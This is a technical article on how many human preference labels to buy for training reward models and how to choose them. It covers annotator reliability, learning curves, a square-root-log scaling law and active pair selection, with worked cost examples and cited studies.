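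Three labels give more information when spread over three pairs than when used on one. If the two answers in a pair are equally likely to be the better one, a label that is right 70% of the time gives 0.119 bits of information about which is better. Three such labels give 0.356 bits in total on three different pairs, but 0.305 on the same pair. It is worth keeping every vote, because recording only the majority verdict reduces the 0.305 bits to 0.247. The verdict alone doesn't show whether the vote was 3–0, which is right 93% of the time, or 2–1, which is right only 70% of the time.

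If pairs are free, as when a developer draws them from existing chat logs, it is better to label more pairs once each than fewer pairs several times. But new pairs may cost money to prepare, because someone has to write the prompt or run an expensive model. If every vote is kept, three labels per pair give more information per dollar than one when preparing a pair costs more than about 27% of the price of a label, or about $0.54 for a $2 label. If only the majority vote is kept, the threshold rises to about $1.70.

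This calculation treats every pair separately, but a reward model learns from many similar pairs at once. If a hundred pairs all test whether a summary should mention the same kind of detail, errors in their labels partly cancel out, even if each pair has only one label. This is a reason to favour variety in training data.

Someone measuring a model wants a precise average over many items, and there the best number of labels per item has a standard formula:

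k = √((cost of an item / cost of a label) × (variance from labelling noise / variance between items))

For example, if an item costs $8 to prepare, a label costs $2 and the noise variance is twice the variance between items, k is √(4 × 2) ≈ 2.8, so the developer should buy three labels per item. If items are free to prepare, it should buy one label per item.

Even a developer that buys mostly single labels should repeat some of them, because it can use the repeats to estimate annotators' accuracy without an answer key. Two independent annotators of accuracy q agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 58% when q is 70%. By this formula, the 73% agreement among the researchers in the Reddit summary project would imply that each was right about 84% of the time.

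That inference requires mistakes to be independent, and they often aren't. Lambert notes that the opening of an answer can have an outsized effect on annotators' choices, so a strong opening may mislead all of them in the same way. Suppose all annotators are wrong about the same fifth of pairs and each is independently right 87.5% of the time about the rest. Each person is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote of three is right only 76.6% of the time, and more labels can't raise that above 80%.

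### When an expert is worth the premium

If crowdworkers know something about the subject, enough of them can replace an expert. The majority vote of nine independent crowdworkers who are each right 70% of the time is about as accurate as one expert who is right 90% of the time. Nine crowdworker comparisons at $2 each cost $18, so paying an expert $50 for one comparison would be poor value.

The cost of matching an expert with crowdworkers rises quickly as the questions get harder. On a point of contract law, crowdworkers might be right 55% of the time. Matching the same expert would then take about 160 of them and cost about $320. If they are only guessing, no number of them will match the expert, and if they share a popular misconception, a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

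A reviewer's value also depends on the decision being made. In the earlier choice about whether to ship a model, a reviewer who was right 60% of the time was worth nothing, because neither verdict would have changed the plan. A reviewer who is right 75% of the time would be worth $15,000. A team that compared the two on price per verdict could easily hire the wrong one.

Expertise is also specific to a subject. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that give each annotator j a reliability βⱼ and change the Bradley–Terry formula to:

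P(j prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βⱼ(r_A − r_B)))

An annotator with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a high β almost always picks the higher-scoring answer. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that a single β for each person can be too simple, since someone may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. Some newer methods let β vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background.

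Once a developer has estimates of β, it can choose the question and the person together. Statisticians measure how precisely an answer pins down an unknown quantity by its Fisher information. For a label on the pair A and B, the information about the gap in scores is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that this annotator picks A. The table compares an annotator whose β is 1 with one whose β is 2:

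| Gap in scores | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a close call) | 0.235 | 0.786 |
| 3 (a clear difference) | 0.045 | 0.010 |

On the close call, the more reliable annotator provides 3.3 times as much information, so the developer should pay up to 3.3 times as much for that label. On the clear difference, the less reliable annotator provides more information, because their occasional slips give some idea of how wide the gap is, while the reliable annotator will pick the better answer almost every time whether the gap is 3 or 6. Neither label is worth much in that case, though, and the main lesson is to keep experts for close calls in their own field.

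A joint selection rule gives every combination of question and person a score like this one, picks the highest, updates its estimates with the answer and repeats. A developer can divide each score by the price of that person's time. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a version that chooses conversations and annotators to reduce the overall uncertainty in the reward model's parameters, which also makes repeated questions about the same feature less likely. All such rules depend on good estimates of β, so the developer has to spend some of the budget on questions that several people answer or that have known answers.

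According to Lambert, the AI researcher John Schulman has asked whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them. A second person could judge more impartially, but in a long conversation the writer would have to wait for each judgment before sending the next message.

### When annotators want different things

The majority-vote calculation assumes that each question has one right answer, which is often not the case. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users want a short, direct reply to a medical question, 40% want a longer one with more warnings, and every annotator reports their own preference. The majority of three random annotators favours the short reply 64.8% of the time. With 101 annotators, this rises to about 98%, so the extra labels remove almost all evidence of what the other 40% prefer.

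Keeping the individual votes preserves the 60–40 split, but a single reward model scores the short reply 0.41 higher whether users disagree or are all nearly indifferent. Training then pushes the language model towards the short reply for all users. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that ignoring differences between users can bias the reward model and make the trained model a poor fit for the people it is meant for.

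Asking people the same question again some weeks later helps separate noise from real differences between them. In the medical example, two random annotators agree 52% of the time, but each almost always agrees with their own earlier answer. If everyone instead preferred the short reply but made mistakes 40% of the time, annotators would agree only 52% of the time both with each other and with their own earlier answers.

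Quality control can mistake differences in taste for errors. A platform that rejects annotators for disagreeing with the majority will remove many of those who want the longer reply, and its survival statistics will look like those of ordinary error checking. Estimates of β have the same weakness, because if the reward model reflects the majority's taste, people with a different taste look unreliable and a joint selection rule will stop asking them. It is safer to test annotators on questions with indisputable answers, as Martín-Urcelay and colleagues did with their attention checks.

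A developer also has to decide what to estimate. Liu, Shi and Sun list four options: an average over everyone, a separate estimate for each group, one for each person, and a compromise designed to hold up across groups. The more detailed options need more labels, because each person supplies only a few. One method they describe predicts a score from information about both the annotator and the answer. It assumes that people differ in a limited number of ways, so labels from one person can inform predictions about others.

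This choice affects whom to recruit. After her first project ended, Katya graded how well a chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate, in conversations where many of the users seemed to be Malaysian and Vietnamese people practising English. A professional writer can judge from the text whether the chatbot followed instructions, but a developer would do better to ask learners in those countries about tone. It has to recruit them before labelling starts, because no later adjustment can recover the views of people it never asked.

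## Deciding how many labels to buy

Once a developer knows what a usable label costs, the number to buy depends on how quickly the benefit of extra labels shrinks. The developer can measure this on a small scale first. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of research on how performance grows with data, describes the basic method. The developer labels some data, extrapolates the learning curve, and stops when further labels would cost more than they are worth. The review adds that standard sample-size formulas, which don't account for the learning method, predict the number badly.

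### From a pilot batch to an order

In practice the method has five steps:

1. Label a pilot batch, drawn at random from the kinds of prompt the finished model will face.
2. Train on nested subsets of the pilot, such as an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of it, so that each subset contains the smaller ones.
3. Test each resulting model on separate prompts and fit a smooth curve to the results.
4. Extend the curve to larger numbers of labels, with an error range.
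5. Buy the next batch if its predicted gain is worth more than its price. Then add the new result to the curve and decide again.

Suppose a team pays $5 per comparison and labels a pilot of 10,000. For each subset it trains a reward model, uses that to train a chatbot, and asks people to compare the chatbot's answers with those of its current product:

| Comparisons used | Share of answers people prefer |
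|---|---|
| 1,250 | 53.0% |
| 2,500 | 55.5% |
| 5,000 | 58.0% |
| 10,000 | 60.3% |

The curve 20√(ln M) − 0.4, where M is the number of comparisons, fits these figures. If the team values each percentage point at $50,000, it can price the next few batches of 10,000:

| Total after the batch | Predicted gain | Value | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.2 points | $112,000 | $50,000 |
| 30,000 | 1.3 points | $64,000 | $50,000 |
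| 40,000 | 0.9 points | $44,000 | $50,000 |

The team should plan to buy two more batches and stop at 30,000.

Measurement error affects how many comparisons the team should buy. If each percentage in the first table has an independent standard error of one point, the curve's coefficient of 20 could plausibly be from 13 to 27. The team should stop at 20,000 comparisons if the coefficient is 13, and go on to 40,000 if it is 27. The next batch is worth buying in either case, so the team can order it now and refit the curve before deciding on another. When the errors are harder to work out, the team can get a range by refitting the curve to many random resamples of the measurements, as Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) do in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*.

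Testing the four chatbots to a standard error of one point takes about 2,500 judgements each, or 10,000 in total, as many as the pilot. Measuring how often each reward model correctly predicts the labels in a held-out set is cheaper, because the same set can be used for all the reward models. But it is harder to put a monetary value on reward-model accuracy, since users never see the reward model.

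### What earlier studies found

The choice of curve matters most beyond the pilot, where the team has no measurements. Stiennon and colleagues made an early estimate in 2020 by training seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. A constant gain per doubling means accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of labels. At $2 per comparison, going from 32,000 to 64,000 comparisons would cost $64,000, and the next doubling would cost $128,000 for the same gain of about 1.1 points.

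Bai and colleagues fitted a formula of the same kind to their data on helpfulness in 2022:

Accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere it gives log(64) as about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. If this formula uses it too, doubling the data adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.0 percentage point, close to the earlier estimate. In base 10, it would add less than half a point.

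The two projects found different effects of model size. In the formula, doubling model size adds only about 0.5 points, half as much as doubling the data, but Stiennon and colleagues gained more from doubling model size than from doubling the data. The formula also did not hold for other data. When Bai and colleagues trained on the summary comparisons, the curves changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion.

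Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons from their simulated labeller, reward models of every size did little better than chance. This differs from a logarithmic curve, where the first labels are the most useful. Using four times as much data helped, but going through the same data four times did not. A team with a pilot of 1,000 labels could therefore see no improvement and wrongly conclude that labels are useless for its task. The threshold may be lower for newer models, since results published in 2026 follow a smooth curve from 600 comparisons upwards. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data beyond the threshold.

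*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) reported that RLHF benefits much less from extra resources than pretraining does. In the reinforcement learning stage, which used more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising but results on mathematics and programming tests soon levelled off. These prompts need no human labels, so the plateau is weak evidence about the value of labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the study as evidence that even a large increase in preference data brings insignificant gains.

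More data for the reward model kept helping. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on solutions to up to 11,000 mathematics questions, then used them to pick the best of 4 or 64 solutions to new questions. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost in a straight line as they increased the training set from an eighth of the questions to all of them. For a given total number of solutions, adding questions helped more than adding solutions to each question. However, the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, and labels that record matters of taste could behave differently.

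*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), which compared four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples each, gives a more direct reason to doubt the value of very large orders. Larger training sets did not always raise scores on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, and sometimes lowered them. A sample of 10,000 examples, or a tenth of the dataset, was often enough. A developer that tests only on held-out examples from its training dataset could keep paying for improvements that do not appear on other tests.

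### The square-root-log law

In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues published the limit mentioned earlier, under which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K) for a KL budget of K. Its precise form is:

Gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The derivation assumes a large pool of possible answers whose true qualities are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A random fraction p of the pool is relevant to each prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about the other answers, so the most the developer can do is find the best of these 2pM.

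The best of N draws from a bell curve improves slowly as N grows because extreme values are rare. On average, the best of 10 draws is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51, the best of 1,000 is 3.24 and the best of 10,000 is 3.85. The average for the best of N draws is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, and this bound gives the part of the formula that depends on M.

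The KL budget separately limits how much training can raise average quality. To favour good answers, the trained model has to shift its probabilities away from the starting model's. By a standard inequality, a shift of K nats can raise average quality by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Both limits apply, so the gain can't exceed the lower one.

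A developer can also get close to the limit. In the proof, the developer takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair once, so 300,000 comparisons cover 774 answers. Error-free labels put all 774 in order. The trained model then draws a random group of relevant answers, small enough to stay within the KL budget, and gives the highest-ranked one. Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the result falls short of the upper limit by a factor of about √2 when the budgets are large. With noisy labels, the developer ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins, and the errors average out as the number of comparisons grows.

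Real answers are not independent draws. A reward model that learns from one answer usually learns something about similar ones, and the theory represents this only crudely, through p. The theory also assumes the developer chooses pairs without knowing anything about their quality. The main reason to use the law is therefore how well it fits experiments.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated labeller to judge answers to 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of the labeller's comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored the choice. They recorded each reward model's peak gain across the different numbers of answers. They repeated the test with tilting, an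 idealised form of reinforcement learning that makes high-scoring answers more likely. In some runs, they added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

They fitted four curves to each set of results. The table gives the share of variation that each curve explained (R²) in four of the ten settings:

| Reward model, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
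| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish √(log M) from log M much less clearly. With exact labels, √(log M) fits significantly better for the two larger reward models, and the two fit about equally well for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fits slightly better for the smallest model and √(log M) fits slightly better for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The law's published fit of 97% to 99% is for exact labels only. With noisy labels, the fit is about 95% to 96%.

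The two curves are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. If they start and end at the same points, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. They differ more outside this range. From 300,000 comparisons to 3 million, √(log M) predicts a further gain equal to 30% of the rise already seen, and log M predicts 37%.

The experiment also differs from how developers normally buy labels. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. A developer that buys one comparison on each of 300,000 prompts gets far more variety for the same number of labels, and its curve may be steeper. The labels were also simulated, with noise that was independent from one label to the next, whereas people share biases and disagree about what they want. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and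 with full training of the language model to future work.

### Why cheaper labels barely change the total bill

Suppose M labels bring a gain of b√(ln M), with b worth $1 million, as in the pilot example, where b is 20 points at $50,000 each. Over the tested range of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) rises by about 1.02, so b is roughly what the developer would pay for the whole improvement over that range.

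One more label adds b / (2M√(ln M)). The developer should keep buying until this falls to the price of a label, c, which happens when:

M√(ln M) = b / (2c)

At $5 a label the right-hand side is 100,000, and the solution is about 31,000 labels. At $1 it is 500,000, and the solution is about 145,000. Solving the equation for a wider range of prices gives:

| Price per label | Labels to buy | Total spending |
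|---|---|---|
| $200 | 954 | $191,000 |
| $5 | 31,000 | $155,000 |
| $1 | 145,000 | $145,000 |
| $0.10 | 1.33 million | $133,000 |

The price falls by a factor of 2,000 from the first row to the last, but spending falls by less than a third. Multiplying both sides of the equation by c/√(ln M) shows why:

Total spending = cM = b / (2√(ln M))

The price affects spending only through √(ln M), which changes very slowly. Enlarging an order by 1% adds about $1,500 of value here, whether the order is for 31,000 labels or 145,000, and adds 1% to the bill. The developer should stop adding labels when 1% of the bill reaches about $1,500, so the bill ends up near $150,000 in both cases.

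Cheaper labels are still worth having. When the price of a label drops from $5 to $1, the developer saves only $10,000 but gets a model worth $231,000 more. To benefit fully from the extra labels, the developer should also raise its KL budget by about 1.5 nats.

The value of quality affects total spending far more than the price of labels does. If b is $2 million, the developer should buy about 60,000 labels at $5 each, for about $300,000. The number doesn't have to be exact. With b at $1 million and the same price, buying half the best number of labels loses about $32,000, and buying twice the best number loses about $49,000. Weeks of work to improve the estimate could easily cost more than either loss.

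The near-constant bill depends on the shape of the curve. Here are the best orders for three curves that all give the same improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons:

| Curve | Order at $5 | Spending at $5 | Order at $1 | Spending at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 31,000 | $155,000 | 145,000 | $145,000 |
| ln M | 33,000 | $164,000 | 164,000 | $164,000 |
| √M | 38,000 | $191,000 | 954,000 | $954,000 |

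Whether √(log M) or log M fits better therefore has little effect on how many labels to buy. The experiments rule out gains that grow with √M, which would make a fivefold price cut raise spending fivefold.

The calculation also assumes that the developer has no cheaper substitute. If AI labels at less than a cent each can supply most of the same information, the developer should buy those first and could then spend much less on human labels. The developer also can't use the equation to decide whether to buy any labels at all, because it leaves out a flat start like the one Gao and colleagues found. That decision requires comparing the total gain with the total price.

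### Buying enough to reach a fixed target

Some teams have to meet a fixed standard, such as a maximum error rate set by a customer, and want the smallest number of labels that meets it. This number is much harder to predict than the gain from the next batch. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) fitted four kinds of curve to an image classifier's results on up to 600,000 photographs, then estimated how many it would need to reach 67% accuracy. The true number was 900,000. The curves' predictions of accuracy at that size were off by only 1% to 6%, but their estimates of the number needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000. The learning curve is so flat by then that a small error in predicted accuracy becomes a large error in the number of photographs.

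Lucas and colleagues found that each kind of curve almost always errs in the same direction. Some kinds are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so fitting several gives rough upper and lower limits. They advise teams to plan for up to five rounds of collection and make a new estimate after each.

A team should also consider what happens if it falls short. Mahmood and colleagues include a penalty for this, P, and choose the total number of labels, q, to minimise:

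Expected cost = c × q + P × (1 − F(q))

Here c is again the price of a label, and F(q) is the estimated probability that q labels are enough. At the best q, one more label reduces the expected penalty by exactly c.

Suppose a team's best estimate is that it needs 50,000 labels to reach its target, with a normally distributed error and a standard error of 10,000. Labels cost $5 each, and missing the target costs $1 million. If the team buys 50,000 labels, it has a 50% chance of failing and an expected cost of $250,000 + $500,000 = $750,000. If it buys 70,000, the chance of failing drops to about 2% and the expected cost to about $373,000. When failure is this expensive, the team should buy well above its best estimate. If it has time for several rounds, it can start with a smaller order and buy more only if it misses the target. In tests on image tasks, planning this way roughly halved the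 chance of failure compared with extrapolation alone.

### When the curve misleads

A fitted curve applies to the model and data that produced it. To save computing costs, a developer might run its pilot on a small model before ordering labels for a large one. Hou and colleagues used one 32-billion-parameter reward model to train language models of different sizes. The average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a model with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. If human preferences behave similarly, a pilot on the small model would overstate b by a factor of more than two, and the developer would order more than twice as many labels as it should.

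The prompts in a large order may differ from those in the pilot. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when the share of newly collected prompts in training rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and attributes the drop to a scarcity of good prompts. The study concerned prompts for reinforcement learning, not labelled comparisons, but a developer that orders ten times as many labels as in its pilot could run into the same shortage.

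Prompts can also change after the pilot in ways that make labels more valuable. If a chatbot starts to attract medical questions, the first few thousand medical labels may help a great deal even when the curve for ordinary conversation is almost flat. Plotting a separate curve for each major kind of prompt would show this. Even a modest change in conversations can distort a forecast. Bai and colleagues overestimated how highly crowdworkers would rate their final models, and much of the error arose because the test conversations differed from the ones crowdworkers had.

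Errors in the test labels make the curve look flatter than it is. If those labels are right 70% of the time and the errors are random, a reward model whose true accuracy rises from 70% to 80% will appear to improve only from 58% to 62%. A team that mistakes this four-point gain for the true gain will buy too few labels. Paying for more careful test labels can correct this without changing the training data.

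The training method may also limit the model's performance. If a team always picks the best of 16 answers, a better reward model soon stops helping, because none of the 16 may be very good. The curve then flattens, and the team may wrongly conclude that it has enough labels. To avoid this, the team should adjust the strength of optimisation for each subset of the pilot, as Aouad and colleagues did when they looked for the peak for each reward model. A less efficient method can also need many more labels for the same result. Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 simulated labels to match a standard method that used 200,000, by updating the model as labels arrived and choosing more informative pairs to label. A team with a flat curve should therefore try a different training setup on its existing labels before deciding to stop buying.

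## Choosing which items to send to people

The learning curves so far describe labels on pairs drawn at random. A developer with more candidate pairs than it can afford to label could use active selection, paying only for the labels that a rule predicts will be most useful. Researchers disagree about how much this saves. In March 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported needing a tenth of the usual number of labels. A month later, researchers in South Korea and Canada found that random drawing did about as well as their selection rule. Part of the disagreement comes from the rules, which can pick quite different pairs from the same pool.

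### Four rules applied to one pool

Suppose a reward model scores answers on clarity, caution and humour. Past labels show that each unit of clarity adds 1 to an answer's score, but they leave open whether people like caution or humour. The team trains an ensemble, a group of reward models that all fit the past labels but differ where those labels leave room. Its four models give caution a weight of +1 or −1 and humour a weight of +1 or −1, in every combination. The pool has six pairs:

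| Pair | What the first answer has more of | Average predicted chance that it wins | Disagreement | D-optimal score | Predicted gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same content in different words | Nothing | 50% | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Medical question | Caution (2 units) | 50% | 0.47 bits | 1.00 | 0 |
| Same medical question, reworded | Caution (2 units) | 50% | 0.47 bits | 1.00 | 0 |
| Birthday message | Humour (1.6 units) | 50% | 0.35 bits | 0.64 | 0 |
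| Clear answer against a garbled one | Clarity (4 units) | 98% | 0 bits | Under 0.01 | 4 |
| Fluent falsehood against a clumsy truth | Clarity (3 units) | 95% | 0 bits | Under 0.01 | 3 |

Uncertainty sampling, the simplest rule, picks the pair where the predicted chance that people prefer one answer over the other is closest to 50%. Four pairs tie here, including one whose two answers have the same content in different words. People would choose between them nearly at random, so their choices would not improve the reward model.

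Ensemble disagreement separates this noise from uncertainty that labels can reduce. It takes the total uncertainty about the next label and subtracts the part that would remain if the team knew which model was right:

Disagreement = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Here p is one model's predicted probability that the first answer wins, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of that prediction in bits. For the pair with the same content, every model predicts 50%, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0. For the medical question, two models predict 88% and two predict 12%. Their average is also 50%, but each model is fairly sure, with an uncertainty of 0.53 bits, so the result is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. If people are evenly split over caution, enough labels will bring all four models close to 50%, and the rule will stop picking such pairs.

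The reworded medical question is a near-duplicate of the original, and the two start with the same score. Once someone answers one of them, the disagreement over the other falls to 0.21 bits, whichever answer that person prefers. The top two pairs therefore provide a total of 0.69 bits, while the medical question and the birthday message provide 0.82.

D-optimal design, which comes from the statistics of experiments, deals with this overlap directly. Liu, Shi and Sun give the information that a comparison provides about the reward model's weights as:

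I = p(1 − p) × Δφ Δφᵀ

Δφ is the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. A pair is informative if the answers differ a lot and it is still uncertain which one the rater will prefer. The rule adds up the pairs' information matrices over a batch and picks the batch whose total has the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible.

When the uncertainties about the weights are independent, a pair's score is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the precision of its weight (one over the weight's variance). In this example, caution and humour start with a precision of 1, and clarity starts with 100. The medical question scores 0.25 × 2² / 1 = 1. Choosing it raises the precision for caution to 2, which halves the score of the reworded version to 0.5, so the birthday message comes next. The calculation doesn't use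 the labeller's answer, so a team can choose a whole batch before anyone judges a pair. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that these methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good the approximations are for deep networks.

D-optimal design can also use labels to reduce uncertainty that no longer affects which answer wins. Suppose the estimated gap between the answers is 5, give or take 3, in one pair and 0.5, give or take 1, in another. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, score each pair by its margin of error minus the size of its estimated gap. The two pairs score −2 and 0.5, so the second gets priority. They analyse a case with d separate weights, all equal to 1 except for one small weight ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a rule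 based only on margins of error needs d/ε² labels to get every sign right, while theirs needs d + 1/ε². With 100 weights and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200. They leave open how much getting more signs right in the reward model improves the language model trained on it.

Rules that favour a large quality gap do almost the opposite. They would pick the pair with the clear answer and the garbled one, although all four models already predict the label with 98% confidence. Labelling this pair would teach us almost nothing about the reward model's weights. The pair can still be good training data for DPO, which learns from the text of both answers as well as the choice between them.

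### What earlier experiments found

Near-duplicates held back early work on real preference data. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, with about 93,000 in the training pool. Selecting comparisons by ensemble disagreement alone did no better than selecting at random on Reddit posts, consistent with a null result from 2022. Only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct, because the pool held several comparisons for many of the posts.

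BAL-PM, a method for choosing which items to label, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen and updates the bonus after each pick within a batch. It needed about 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict human preferences on Reddit posts equally well. On news summaries, a type of text absent from the training pool, it needed about 68% fewer. The reduction on Reddit posts stayed at 31% to 33% when the researchers replaced the underlying 7-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. They didn't train a chatbot with the resulting reward models.

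OpenAI used a different kind of active selection in its 2023 process-supervision study, which paid people to check each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. The company favoured solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. In a smaller experiment with a simulated labeller, it estimated that labelling was about 2.6 times as efficient with this method as with uniform selection. The method requires a known correct answer, which developers rarely have for questions about tact or tone.

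Even plain uncertainty sampling can work well when the same items are compared repeatedly. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated 100 items with hidden quality scores. Its method, Swiss InfoGain, runs comparisons in rounds, like a chess tournament. It pairs items to maximize p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that one item beats the other, so each item meets others of similar strength. Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the standard Bradley–Terry method with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to beat it.

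That is a reduction of about 86%, but the task is much easier than choosing pairs for a reward model. The 100 items form only 4,950 possible pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair more than three times on average. A near-tie between two items helps to place both in the ranking, and errors average out over later rounds. A reward model, by contrast, usually has to score chatbot answers that nobody has compared with anything before.

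### A tenfold saving with a simulated labeller

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind select pairs by ensemble disagreement. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model writes 16 answers to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all attached to the same reward model, then predicts which answer the labeller will prefer in each of the 120 possible pairs. The labeller receives the pair whose predictions have the highest variance across the ensemble. In the pool above, this variance is 0.145 for each medical question, 0.110 for the birthday message and zero for the rest, so it ranks the pairs in the same order as the measure in bits.

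One prompt was to classify a remark about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral". Only a choice between the answers in the second pair would show how people judge the remark.

After every 64 labels, the method updates both the reward model and the language model, so the next answers come from a slightly better model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a standard method trained on 200,000. The standard method was offline, meaning it collected all its labels on answers from the starting model before training began. The comparison therefore combines the benefits of online updating and selection.

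An intermediate version helps separate the gains from online training and selection. Like the full method, it updates after every 64 labels, but it sends the labeller two of the 16 answers at random. Comparing it with the offline method shows the gain from online training, and comparing it with the full method shows the gain from selection. Asghari and colleagues credit both with large gains, so the tenfold figure should not be attributed to selection alone. The exact contribution of each can't be calculated, because they present the comparison only as curves and give no label count for the intermediate version.

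Even the gain from online training has several causes. The online versions train the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers, while the offline method uses random pairs. The online versions also train on extra prompts that nobody labels, and they add a small positive constant to each training signal. Without the constant, online training improved the model for a while and then made it much worse.

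The labeller was a larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It chose between answers with exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities that the smaller reward model assumes. It was also used to evaluate the final models on 1,000 new prompts. The saving could be smaller with real people.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels chosen by their method would match a billion labels used offline, a 1,000-fold gain. They fitted the same curve to the win rates of both methods:

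Win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants for each method. For the gain to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. If the ratio were 2.0, the gain at a million labels would be 500-fold, and at 1.8 about 230-fold. The projection also requires the offline curve to hold at 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment. Label buyers are better off planning around the measured tenfold gain and ignoring the projection.

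### Where random choice did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection in online DPO, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and learns from the labels on them. The active rule first picks the prompts on which the model's own answers are least predictable, then picks the pairs of answers to those prompts with the largest gap in the reward that DPO implies. Reward models and GPT-5 models acted as labellers, and the same labeller judged each finished model against its starting point.

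The results for their largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, favoured random choice:

| Labeller and judge | Win rate with random choice | Win rate with active selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Active selection had no consistent advantage across three smaller models. It helped most in some settings where training tended to collapse. When a weak reward model labelled answers for harmlessness, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model lost an average of 12.4 percentage points on standard tests with random choice and only 0.4 with active selection, though the three random-choice runs differed hugely. But active selection doesn't reliably prevent collapse. In another setting, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random choice.

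The experiments also show how misleading a win rate can be. In one setting, a Gemma model's answers became shorter until all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet its win rate was above 70% according to the reward model that had labelled its training data.

Active selection took about 20 times as much computing time as random choice. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice. Oh and colleagues conclude that the extra computing is hard to justify. They acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule, on models with at most 7 billion parameters, and that larger models may behave differently.

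### Large gaps help some kinds of training

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs of answers, and the rules that look for large quality gaps did very well. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote answers, and a large language model did the labelling. The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, use an ensemble to estimate each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. DRTS draws a plausible score for every answer and picks the answer with the highest, then draws new scores and picks the answer with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer could most plausibly beat the other by a wide margin.

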